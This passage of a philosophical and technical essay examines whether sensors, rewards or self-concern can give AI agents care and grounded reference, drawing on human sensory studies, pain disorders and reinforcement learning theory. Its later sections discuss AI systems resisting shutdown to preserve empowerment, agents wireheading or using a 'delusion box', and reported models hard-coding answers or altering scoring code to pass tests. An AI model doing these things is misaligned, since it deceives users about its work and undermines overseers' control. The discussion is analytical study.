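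Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space. They described becoming more aware of where things were in relation to one another, including things they couldn't see, rather than feeling a magnetic field. "Space is getting wider and deeper", one of them said in the sixth week. The control group's ratings of their sense of space did not increase. But when König and colleagues led people along a winding path and asked them to return to the start, the belt made no significant difference.

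With so few people, that test could easily have missed an effect. Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023) used a larger group and a harder environment in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*. Twenty-seven people wore a belt for about nine hours a day for six weeks, then spent two and a half hours exploring a virtual city in which the belt signalled a virtual north. A control group of 26 explored the same city without a belt or the six weeks of training.

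The belt wearers' typical error when pointing towards buildings was about 10 degrees smaller than the control group's. They were also better at putting buildings back in their correct places, and they typically found their way to a destination 44 seconds faster. Their biggest advantage was in pointing north, which they did with the belt switched off. Their typical error was 80 degrees smaller, but this is weak evidence of greater skill because nobody had told the control group where north was.

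The gains in finding buildings and routes were small by the researchers' own measure. They may also be less certain than the statistics suggest, since Schmidt and colleagues compared thousands of individual attempts, and attempts by the same person are not independent. The study also cannot separate the effect of a new sense from the effect of having useful information, because the control group had no compass. Still, the wearers had clearly learned something from the signal that they could use without it.

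The belt translates something people can't sense into something they can, as Demski describes. A few weeks of walking around seems to be enough to make sense of a signal as simple as the direction of north. The computationalist's opponent in the dialogue expects integration to be much harder, saying that a data stream connected to a person's inner ear would be of little use without "a miniature civilization" to make sense of it. The opponent is right that integration takes work, which the wearers did by moving about and noticing how the signal changed.

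These gains also fit Sahil's view that agents absorb new information into what already matters to them. A person who learns to feel north still wants to get home, and now has a better idea of which way to go. According to *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations of the Blind*, sighted wearers in earlier studies reported a strong feeling that they would never get lost again. Two blind wearers also felt more secure outdoors, for example when taking a shortcut across an open space. The belt made them feel this way by giving them information relevant to a worry they already had.

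### Faces without feeling

Other new signals have had less emotional effect. Starting in the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built devices that let blind people "see" with their skin. A television camera captured an image, and an array of small stimulators reproduced it as a pattern of vibrations on the person's back, abdomen or thigh. Later versions used a grid of electrodes on the tongue.

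*Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) reports that trained users of stimulator arrays with 100 to 1,032 points could recognise faces, and could hit a ball as it rolled off a table with more than 95% accuracy. One man worked on an electronics assembly line with the stimulators against his abdomen. With enough practice, users experienced the image as out in space instead of on their skin.

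But experienced users were disappointed by how little they felt. They could perceive a picture of a nude model, but it had no emotional effect on them. Perceiving the face of a wife or girlfriend was unpleasant because it conveyed none of the feeling they expected. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compared this to swear words in a language learned as an adult, which a speaker can understand without being shocked.

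This is probably the best human evidence for Sahil's claim that sensors transfer information but not care. The men presumably already cared about their wives, yet the image of a face, unlike the belt's signal, didn't evoke the concern it should have.

The flatness may have been partly due to the images, which at that time were black and white with no greys. In an article by Zimmer (1993), Bach-y-Rita said that a person in the laboratory might take a minute to recognise a face. Someone who slowly works out a face from a pattern of vibrations might recognise it without feeling much, as they might when reading a description of it. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues also give no figures for how many users felt this way.

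Children reacted differently. A blind baby using one of the devices smiled when he recognised a toy and reached for it, and a ten-year-old was enchanted by a flickering candle. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues thought that adults might develop similar feelings after using a device for a long time. If so, a signal that evokes no emotion at first could come to evoke it through use, although the device would not have supplied the emotion.

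The users' experience is also relevant to whether reference depends on care. A man who perceived his wife's face without warmth still recognised it as hers, so a perception can be about someone without the usual feeling for them. His case doesn't show that an agent with no cares could recognise anyone, because he had plenty of other concerns, including his disappointment.

### Alarms for numb hands

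Leprosy can destroy the nerves that carry pain. The surgeon Paul Brand, who treated people with leprosy in India and the United States, concluded that most of their open sores and missing fingers came from this loss of feeling. Without pain to warn them, they wore down their hands and feet.

In WORLD's *Thanking God for the blessing of pain*, Anne Brett describes this happening to her mother, one of Brand's patients. Her mother once washed dishes in water so hot that her rubber gloves melted onto her fingers, and she didn't notice. Another time, she saw blood in the sink and found that she had cut a tendon on a crystal vase.

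In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, Brand recalls trying to use sensors to give such people the warning they lacked. His team made gloves with pressure sensors that set off an audible alarm when the wearer pressed too hard. Wearers often heard the alarm and carried on. Someone turning a screwdriver, for instance, would decide to finish the job and keep turning. The team also tried warning lights, which worked no better.

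The team then replaced the alarm with an electric shock to the armpit, where the patients could still feel pain. This got their attention, but some switched the system off before doing something that would trigger a shock, then switched it on again afterwards. Brand concluded that a warning had to be both unpleasant and out of the wearer's control. He eventually gave up the project, partly because the sensors were expensive and kept breaking.

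Brand's patients had every reason to protect their hands, and the alarm told them when they were in danger. The nuclear workers with dosimeters suggested that a new sensor can extend an existing concern to a danger people can't feel. Brand's experience shows that this extension can fail at the moment when it matters. The shock gave wearers a stronger motive, but it was a motive to avoid the shock, which they could do without protecting their hands. (Designers who train machines by reward face a similar problem.)

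Wearers may have ignored the alarms for more ordinary reasons. People have reason to distrust unreliable equipment, and someone who needs to finish a job may knowingly accept a small injury. People who feel pain do this too. Brand complained that Americans with healthy nerves took pills to suppress their bodies' warnings and went on overworking and overeating. So a person who overrides an alarm may still care about their body.

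Better sensors have since become available. According to the University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013), its researchers helped develop a glove whose fabric detects pressure, temperature, roughness and humidity. A hospital in New Delhi was testing it at the time. The glove could warn a wearer who doesn't know that a metal mug is hot. Whether it would stop someone who knows and picks up the mug anyway depends on how the warning affects them.

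### Pain that never arrives and pain that doesn't matter

Sahil's argument about pain relies on people who lack it from birth, but Demski's two essays give their condition different names. *What, if not agency?* calls it congenital pain insensitivity, while *Questioning Computationalism* calls it congenital pain asymbolia and defines it as detecting pain without feeling motivated to avoid it. These are separate conditions, since people with insensitivity lack the information pain provides, while people with asymbolia have that information but don't care about it.

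People with congenital insensitivity to pain don't receive pain signals. In 2006, the geneticist James Cox and colleagues traced one form of the condition to a gene that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. The six children they examined, from three related families in northern Pakistan, had never felt pain but could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. All of them had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when they were small, and adults had often discovered their broken bones only after noticing a limp or an unused arm. The researchers had first heard about a boy who performed in the street by pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof.

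In pain asymbolia, the pain signal arrives but the person seems not to mind it. It usually begins in adulthood, after a stroke or other brain damage, so Demski's remark that many people with the condition don't survive to adulthood can't be about asymbolia. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described an early case in 1928. When they pricked a woman's palm, she smiled, said it hurt, and held out her hand for more. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could recognise painful stimuli but reacted to them weakly or not at all. All six had damage to the insula, a brain region involved in sensing the state of the body.

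The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that patients with asymbolia have only the sensation. Colin Klein argued instead, in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), that pain motivates people because they care about keeping their bodies intact, and that people with asymbolia have lost that care. His best evidence is that Berthier's patients also failed to react normally to threatening gestures and words. The loss of unpleasantness in pain can't explain why someone ignores a raised fist, because a raised fist doesn't hurt.

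David Bain accepts that these patients have lost their care for their bodies, but denies that their pain is otherwise normal. He thinks pain is unpleasant because it presents bodily damage as bad, and that it no longer does so for someone who doesn't care about the damage. Frédérique de Vignemont connects care with the sense that a body is one's own. In *Mind the Body* (2018), she argues that this sense depends on a map the brain uses to determine which body to protect. Philip Gerrans also thinks asymbolia involves a change in the sense of self, and compares it to depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own experiences.

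The reactions to threats make Klein's view more convincing than a view about pain alone. But the evidence comes from few people, and some of them had other effects of brain damage. Schilder and Stengel's patient, for example, had trouble understanding language, which could explain a failure to react to a verbal threat.

If Klein is right, asymbolia is a human example of an agent whose sensor works but who doesn't care about what it detects, and adding another sensor would not help. It is also evidence that people can still refer to pain after they stop caring about it, since the woman who smiled was correct when she said that the pin hurt. But she had felt ordinary pain for years before her brain damage and may have learned what the word meant while she still cared.

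People born without pain can't have learned the word that way. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve of them and found that they could recognise pain in faces and rated the painfulness of injuries described in words much as other people did. They gave lower ratings than other people did when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody showed a reaction. Their word "pain" seems to refer to the same thing as everyone else's, though they learned about it from other people. But like the man who perceived his wife's face, they had many other things to care about.

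### Missing information or missing motivation?

Sahil says that people with congenital insensitivity to pain know they need to look after themselves but suffer from akrasia, the failure to do what one believes one should. He expects AI systems to be similar, in that an otherwise superintelligent system might know how to protect itself and still not really try.

In *What, if not agency?*, Demski is unsure whether Sahil has the medical facts right. He asks whether people with the condition really die younger and whether akrasia is the reason. He cites an encyclopedia entry that attributes their injuries to not noticing when something is wrong, which would make pain useful mainly as a source of information.

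The children in Pakistan fit the encyclopedia's explanation. A child who doesn't know her leg is broken can't decide to rest it, even if she wants to walk properly again. Brett's mother didn't know her gloves were melting either. Brand taught his patients other ways to protect themselves, which would make little sense if their only problem were that they didn't care.

Early deaths also have causes other than akrasia. In one form of the condition, children can't sweat or feel pain, and an often-cited estimate is that overheating kills about a fifth of them by the age of three. Deaths from overheating aren't evidence of how motivated a person without pain is. The boy who jumped off the roof may be a better example for Sahil, but he had never been hurt by a fall and may have misjudged the danger. He had also been getting attention for years by doing things that would hurt anyone else.

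Some wearers of Brand's gloves heard the alarm and kept turning the screwdriver, so information is not the whole explanation. But they had lost their sense of pain to disease, so their behavior can't show how people born without it would respond to a warning. Researchers could test Sahil's claim more directly by giving people with the congenital condition reliable warnings and recording how often they act on them. For now, the evidence suggests that many injuries come from not noticing damage, and that a warning that isn't unpleasant may prevent only some of them.

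In *Questioning Computationalism*, Demski suggests that pain is feedback that rules out bad ideas about what is safe. Someone without it has to rely much more on the beliefs and habits they start with, and evolution has not prepared people to live without pain. Demski doubts that having a living body solves this problem, because being made of many small living things doesn't guarantee that their concerns will reach the whole person. Sahil answers that a person simply is those living things, and that the solution is to have trillions of sets of starting assumptions in constant dialogue, rather than one. Leprosy supports Demski's doubt. The cells of a numb hand stay alive and keep repairing themselves, but once the nerves are dead, the person may learn of an injury only by seeing blood.

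Pain also has a role that doesn't fit neatly under information or motivation. In *The Challenge of Pain* (1982), Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall describe a Canadian student, known as Miss C., who was born unable to feel pain. She was intelligent and, as a doctor's daughter, had good access to medical advice. As a child, she burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. She later developed severe joint problems because she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep as other people do. She died at 29 of infections that doctors could not control.

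Most people make these small movements without noticing discomfort or deciding to move. Even if Miss C. had known all about joints and wanted very much to protect hers, she might still not have turned over in her sleep. An engineer could reproduce this function of pain in a robot with pressure sensors and a rule for redistributing its weight, whether or not the robot cared about its joints.

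## Can a reward signal supply the care that other sensors lack?

Demski's main objection to Sahil is that machine learning already has a kind of sensor that does more than provide information. An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives observations, which carry information about its situation, and rewards, which are numbers that shape what it pursues. In *Questioning Computationalism*, Demski calls the reward a "care-shaping channel". If a damage sensor on a robot's gears feeds only into the observations, the robot may detect that the gears are grinding and carry on, like Brand's patients with the screwdriver. But an engineer could connect the same sensor to the reward. "We can punish gear-grinding", Demski writes, adding that this part of the training could happen in simulation to avoid damaging the real gears.

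Sahil replied that it is unclear what kind of caring this would be. He thinks calling the signal pain or reward is a metaphor, and that a "digital precarity" makes the metaphor possible. By this he presumably means that training overwrites behaviour that scores badly, so something in the program is at risk.

### How a reward changes behaviour

Suppose the kitchen robot can lift a heavy pan quickly or slowly. A quick lift earns 5 points because it saves time, and a slow one earns 3. Three out of four quick lifts grind the gears, and a vibration sensor detects this every time. As long as the sensor supplies only observations, the robot will still lift quickly even if it learns to predict the grinding perfectly, because quick lifts earn more points.

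The engineer then subtracts 4 points whenever the sensor detects grinding, so that a quick lift that grinds the gears earns only 1. After each lift, the robot revises its estimate of what that kind of lift is worth:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.25 × (points received − old estimate).

If the first three quick lifts all grind the gears, the estimate for quick lifts falls from 5 to 4, then 3.25, then 2.69. That is less than 3, so the robot switches to lifting slowly. The switch is right, since quick lifts now earn 2 points on average. The sensor and its readings are still the same, but the robot now acts on them.

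The effect can spread to readings that earn no points themselves. As *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explains, an agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

where R(t) is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and a faint hum always comes three steps before grinding, the hum is a sign of a loss worth 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 points. The robot will learn to slow down when it hears the hum, though nobody told it that the hum mattered.

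Demski is therefore right that a designer can connect a sensor to what an agent pursues. It is harder to say whether the robot slows down for the sake of its gears or only for the points.

### Rewards based on the agent's own condition

The engineer chose the 4-point penalty arbitrarily. An animal's rewards depend on what its body needs, so food is worth more to it when it is hungry. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way to calculate rewards from needs. They describe an animal's internal state by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its state is from the ideal:

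D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of variable i and hᵢ* is its ideal value, while n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after).

If n is 4 and m is 2, a robot whose only need is charge has a drive equal to the square of the gap between its charge and the ideal. Gaining two units of charge earns a reward of 8² − 6² = 28 when the gap is 8 units, but only 3² − 1² = 8 when the gap is 3. If the motor is also 4 units too hot, the second reward falls from 8 to about 2.3, much as food is less rewarding to a thirsty animal.

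Keramati and Gutkin proved that a policy that maximises these discounted rewards also minimises the discounted total of the drive over time. The result requires discounting, because without it the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A robot that let its gap grow from 1 to 9 and then recharged back to 1 would have a total of 0, the same as a robot that kept its gap at 1. With γ at 0.9, a robot that loses 80 points by running down its battery and gains 80 by recharging five steps later has a discounted total of about −33.

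The theory also explains how an animal can act before a need arises. In one experiment, experimenters gave animals a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with homeostatic rewards learned to do the same.

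But in Keramati and Gutkin's account, an animal has to estimate even a reward based on its body's needs, and the estimate can be wrong. Food takes time to affect the body, so they suggest that the brain estimates the reward from taste. Very tasty food can then seem to meet a need that it doesn't meet, which is how they explain some overeating.

Other researchers have looked for a reward that doesn't require anyone to list the agent's needs. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, suggest it as a value that could be an agent's own in the sense Froese and Ziemke require. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions, A, to its next sensor state, S:

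E = max I(S; A).

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If a robot in the middle of a room can move in four directions and can tell the results apart, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it in the same place, it has only three distinguishable outcomes and 1.58 bits. If its gears seize, it has 0 bits. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high would therefore avoid grinding its gears, even if no one had programmed it to protect them.

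Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, because an agent in that condition can't do anything to recover. A switched-off robot has no empowerment, even if its battery is full. They conclude that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. They acknowledge that empowerment doesn't make an agent precarious. If an agent's existence depends on its own activity, empowerment gives it a reason to protect that existence.

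Empowerment is also defined in terms of sensor readings. A robot with a remote control and a 64-channel television can produce 64 different pictures by pressing a button, which gives it 6 bits of empowerment. By this measure, being able to change channels is three times as valuable as being able to move around the kitchen.

### From reward to reference

Training may also determine what an agent's states refer to. Many philosophers of biology think that the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function because thumping didn't help animals survive. Teleosemantics extends this idea to representation. A cell in the visual cortex represents edges if it carries information about edges and if evolution or learning preserved it for that reason. When an optical illusion makes the cell fire when no edge is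 present, the cell misrepresents what is there.

On this theory, one of the robot's states refers to grinding if training preserved it because it helped the robot avoid grinding. The state is wrong if it becomes active when the gears are running smoothly, even if the robot has nothing at stake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the theory to language models. They think it is fairly easy to show that a model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the text it learned from. People's contact with what they talk about can also be indirect, since most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. It is harder to show that the states have the function of carrying this information, since a model's basic task is to predict the next piece of text.

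Their clearest argument concerns preference tuning, in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes the model favour the kind they ranked highly. Factual accuracy is usually one of the criteria. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give accurate answers, it acquires the function of tracking the facts that make them accurate. It can have this function even if the model makes many mistakes, just as prey animals' alarm states represent predators even though the animals often react to predators that aren't there.

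Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, represented the board internally. When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas, because most text doesn't follow rules as strict as a game's.

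Their account also explains why giving a model a body may not help. SayCan, an early system, used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the language model didn't learn from the robot's successes and failures, so its words gained no new connection to the world from the robot's cameras and motors. In a later system, RT-2, the model itself was trained on robot actions, and this feedback may have given some of its states functions tied to physical success.

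One objection to the theory is that it makes reference depend too much on history. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an untrained model whose random initial settings happen to match a trained model's exactly. They accept that the untrained model's states wouldn't refer to anything until it began to learn, even though the two models would give identical answers. Some philosophers have tried to remove history from the theory, but Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all such versions face a dilemma. History also complicates Demski's suggestion to train in simulation, because a robot punished only for grinding simulated gears might have a state that refers to simulated grinding.

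Another objection is that the theory makes reference too easy. A reader of a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep machines at a set temperature or speed, and keep the settings that work. A defender of the theory could accept that such a controller represents temperature in a very basic way, since Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models can refer to things, not that they understand anything.

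Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects this approach. Cojocariu sees grounding as an achievement of organisms, a "concern-laden encounter with the world" that even very simple minds can have without representing anything. On this view, language coordinates with the encounter but doesn't create it. Cojocariu agrees with Sahil that knowing and caring belong together. But if grounding means this sort of encounter, Cojocariu may be describing something different from what Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, and a model could lack the encounter while its words still referred to cups.

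A more serious problem for the robot is that the theory may not determine which of two things a state refers to. In an example philosophers often discuss, a frog has a state that makes it snap at flies. Evolution preserved this state because it helped frogs catch flies, but the state responds to any small dark moving thing, and in the frog's usual surroundings those things were mostly flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss such worries as misguided because they think theories of content should be judged by how well they explain behaviour. That may be reasonable for a frog, but it is less reasonable for preference tuning, where people reward the answers they believe to be accurate. A state that tracked what people would believe could survive this training as well as one that tracked the facts, and the two would lead to different behaviour whenever people were wrong.

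### The gears or the reading?

The robot has the same problem with its gears, because its reward also comes from a sensor reading. The engineer wanted the robot to keep the gears intact, but it gets points for a low reading on the vibration sensor.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about what earns it points. G is that it earns them by keeping the gears from grinding, and S is that it earns them by keeping the sensor quiet. After 1,000 lifts, it compares them using Bayes' rule:

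P(G | data) / P(S | data) = P(G) / P(S) × P(data | G) / P(data | S).

If the sensor has been right every time, both hypotheses predict the rewards equally well. The last fraction is then 1, and the robot's relative confidence in G and S doesn't change. If a loose wire has made the sensor miss some grinding, the data favour S, because the points followed the sensor. If both hypotheses allow for an unexplained reward in 1% of lifts, each missed case multiplies the odds of S over G by 99. The robot would be right to conclude this, since S is true.

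A second vibration sensor would catch the loose wire, but the reward would then depend on both sensors, and the robot could earn it by keeping both quiet. As with the cameras in the SmartVault, extra sensors make the false solution harder to achieve but don't remove it. Demski accepts the general point, saying that an agent trained by reward can never rule out the hypothesis that it should seize control of the reward, just as living people can't settle what, if anything, follows death. A sane agent must therefore rely on its prior, the assumptions it has before it sees any data.

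The computationalist in Demski's dialogue isn't worried by this, because he thinks all feedback is indirect. He never sees what his donations achieve, but he can still choose charities intelligently. A heat-seeking missile can't learn from hitting its target, because the impact destroys it, but it can still home in on it. His opponent answers that someone who relies on indirect feedback might be wrong about how to judge charities and never find out. The computationalist agrees, but says he can get better information with more effort.

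The missile is a weaker example than it looks. It didn't need feedback about hits because its designers had seen which test missiles hit their targets and kept the designs that worked. The example does show that a machine can pursue something beyond its readings if someone with access to the target designs it to do so.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a bar that sent an electric current into their brains. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) recounts that some rats neglected eating to press it. AI researchers say an agent is "wireheading" when it secures its reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to measure.

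The gear-grinding robot could do this by unplugging its vibration sensor. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a more general method, which they called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's inputs, and the agent can program it to change those inputs. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the rats' electrode.

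Ring and Orseau imagined an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, where the largest possible reward is 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, because the agent receives 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

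P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.6, the agent will use the box once it is about 71% sure that the box exists. With an average reward of 0.9, that threshold rises to about 91%. Making honest work more rewarding only delays the decision, since the agent can become surer by exploring.

Ring and Orseau then considered agents without a reward signal. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations can program the box to show them, and one whose goal is to predict its inputs can make the box output something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box most of the time, because it learns little from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau compared wireheading to drug use, but noted that the reward-seeking agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone. It can still see the world accurately, so its map-like care,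 in Demski's terms, would be unharmed.

These arguments concern ideal agents that plan to maximise future reward, and training by reward doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward changes a network during training, but the network needn't aim at reward afterwards. The robot that learned to lift slowly might continue to do so after the engineer disconnected the reward. It may never have considered unplugging the sensor, so training would never have rewarded it for doing so. This makes wireheading less certain than Ring and Orseau's formula suggests, but it doesn't explain what the robot's habit is for.

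Systems in use do exploit faulty rewards. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside testers reported many cases of models that were asked to write working software but only made the tests pass, for example by hard-coding the expected answers or altering the code that scored them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It differs somewhat from wireheading, since most of these models weren't receiving any reward at the time but had learned to pursue something close to what their training had measured.

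The rewards had shaped the models' behaviour very effectively, but towards passing tests rather than writing good software. Some of the models could say, when asked, that this wasn't what the user wanted, so more information about the user's wishes would not have helped them. Sahil could reasonably cite this as knowledge without care, but it also supports Demski's claim that rewards shape what a system pursues.

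### Goals about the world

Hibbard proposed that an agent should judge its success by its model of the world rather than by its observations. His example is his dogs, whose happiness is one of his goals. He can't see them as he writes, but their silence leads him to believe they are resting in the kitchen. He uses this mental model to judge that they are reasonably happy, and he would avoid anything that made the model inaccurate.

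An agent of this kind first finds the model that best explains its history of actions and observations. It then uses that model to estimate how likely various hidden states of the world are, and averages their values weighted by those probabilities. If whole gears are worth 1 and damaged gears 0, the robot's success is the probability that its gears are whole. When the sensor is working and quiet, that probability might be 0.98. If the robot unplugs the sensor after hearing a loud crunch, the sensor is just as quiet, but the model also accounts for the crunch and the unplugging. The probability might then be 0.3, so unplugging the sensor no longer makes the robot more successful by its own standard.

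*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about a true goal it doesn't know, rather than as the goal itself. The agent takes into account that its own actions may have distorted the signal, so a reward it has tampered with gives it little evidence about the goal.

Hibbard's approach requires the designer to say which part of the model the goal concerns. The robot learns its model after the designer has written the goal, so the designer can't point to the part labelled "gears". Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as descriptions, pictures or sounds, and having it search its model for a match. He acknowledges that the agent may find no match and then fail or keep looking. He demonstrated the approach with two simple examples but did not prove that it works in general.

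A wrong match seems more dangerous than no match. Pictures of undamaged gears might match the gears, or they might match how gears look to an inspection camera. If they match the camera's view, the robot would again be pursuing a reading, now with the help of an accurate model. A designer can add more pictures and descriptions, but these are also data, which did not resolve the earlier ambiguity between gears and readings.

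Hibbard's agent can't care about its gears, as opposed to its sensor, until something in it refers to gears. This reverses part of the enactivists' argument, which says that an agent's states can't be about anything unless the agent cares about something. Perhaps reference and care have to develop together, as Sahil believes. Or the agent could learn a concept of gears by predicting and moving, as the simulated rat learned its concept of space, and its designer could then attach the goal to that concept. Care wouldn't have to come first, but the designer would need a reliable way to find the right concept.

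### Agents that leave themselves out

A reward signal can also fail to protect an agent that doesn't know it is part of the world. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what perfect learning would achieve.

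AIXI is separate from the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running their mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is also more powerful than any environment it can consider, so none of those environments can contain a copy of it.

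AI safety researchers call one consequence the anvil problem, because AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer without understanding that this would end its thinking. Adding a thermometer and a damage sensor to that computer would give AIXI more numbers to predict, and it could learn that some actions lead to high readings and low rewards. But it could not learn from experience what happens after its own destruction, and it has no hypothesis in which its choices come from the machine under the anvil. The sleeper's copy in the alien computer could at least understand a message that its processor was overheating.

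*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, contrasts a game-player called Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to understand. Emmy is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of parts. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she has no fixed boundary where inputs enter and outputs leave. The lack of a fixed boundary is also a problem for Demski's two channels, because in a real robot the observation channel and the reward channel are both wires that the robot can reach.

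The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and find that it can fail even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns the pattern. Their result assumes that an adversary chose the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that after a standard adjustment to its probabilities, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment of this kind.

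Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed about ten years earlier. Its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what other machines with access to the same device will do, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat an opportunity to improve its own thinking.

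Solving the anvil problem wouldn't prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the world can alter. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's program is one that does nothing useful, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The delusion box gives it the maximum reward for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to protect its code.

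Much like a creature with self-concern, this agent acts to preserve itself and needs accurate information about threats. But it doesn't care about gears, cups or anything else its designers rewarded it for. Sahil expects a wireheaded AI to disintegrate, because he thinks an agent neglects whatever it doesn't value for its own sake. Ring and Orseau's result suggests that an agent might look after itself because its rewards depend on its survival, provided it understands that it can be destroyed.

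### Many signals instead of one

Demski expects Sahil's side to bring up wireheading, and answers that "It is not as if biology is immune". The idea of wireheading came from experiments on rats, and people take drugs that produce pleasure without what normally comes with it. Brand's patients switched off the shocks that would have protected their hands. If wireheading shows that a machine's reward can't produce care, it seems to show the same about animals' rewards.

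The comparison shows that people have this problem too, but not that machines have it to the same degree. Most people who could take heroin don't, and many of them avoid it because they care about things that heroin would make them neglect. Hibbard's agent would likewise decide not to use a delusion box it knew about. Demski would explain people's restraint by saying that evolution has given them a good prior, in which case designers would need to give machines an equally good one.

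As a better solution, Sahil advises Demski to "go polyterminal in terms of feedback", which means replacing a single source of feedback with trillions that constantly communicate, as he believes the cells of a body do. Demski had written that he did not yet understand what Sahil's solution was, and Sahil's answer doesn't explain how the sources would communicate.

A robot with 1,000 joints, each with its own sensor and small learning program, would illustrate the proposal. If the robot tampered with one sensor, the other 999 programs would still respond to the real condition of their joints. Tampering with every sensor would be much more work than tampering with a single reward. But this protection disappears if the robot adds the signals into one total, because it can then tamper with the total. It is also weaker if all the sensors share a power supply or an amplifier.

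Cells have a further advantage over these joints. A cell that runs out of sugar dies, whatever signal the brain receives about it. The animal can't prevent this by falsifying a reading, so selection among cells or animals depends on whether they actually got sugar. This may be what Sahil means when he asks for sensors with some care for themselves.

The rats are a difficult case for Sahil, however, because their billions of living cells, each with its own needs, didn't stop them from pressing the bar instead of eating. He could reply that the experimenters had bypassed the normal dialogue by putting an electrode into the brain. That is true, but a machine that can alter its own wiring could do the same to itself. A thousand local signals would protect it only if they could still affect what it did next.

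## Do machines built with needs keep their bearings better?

Besides making an agent care about things, self-concern might keep its internal states attached to the right things when its sensors or surroundings change. If so, a machine that has to look after itself should recover from such changes better than a similar machine that doesn't. Researchers have built several machines with something like needs, and many of them recovered. But those machines could also detect that things were going wrong and change in response, and that ability alone might explain the recovery.

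### Robots with their eyes swapped

In 1962, J. G. Taylor described an experiment in which a person gradually adapted to spectacles that distorted their vision. In 2000, Di Paolo gave simulated robots a similar problem in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*.

The robots steered towards a series of lights, using sensors on their left and right. When a neuron in a robot's control network left its set range of activity, its connections began to change. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select robots that kept finding lights while their neurons stayed in range.

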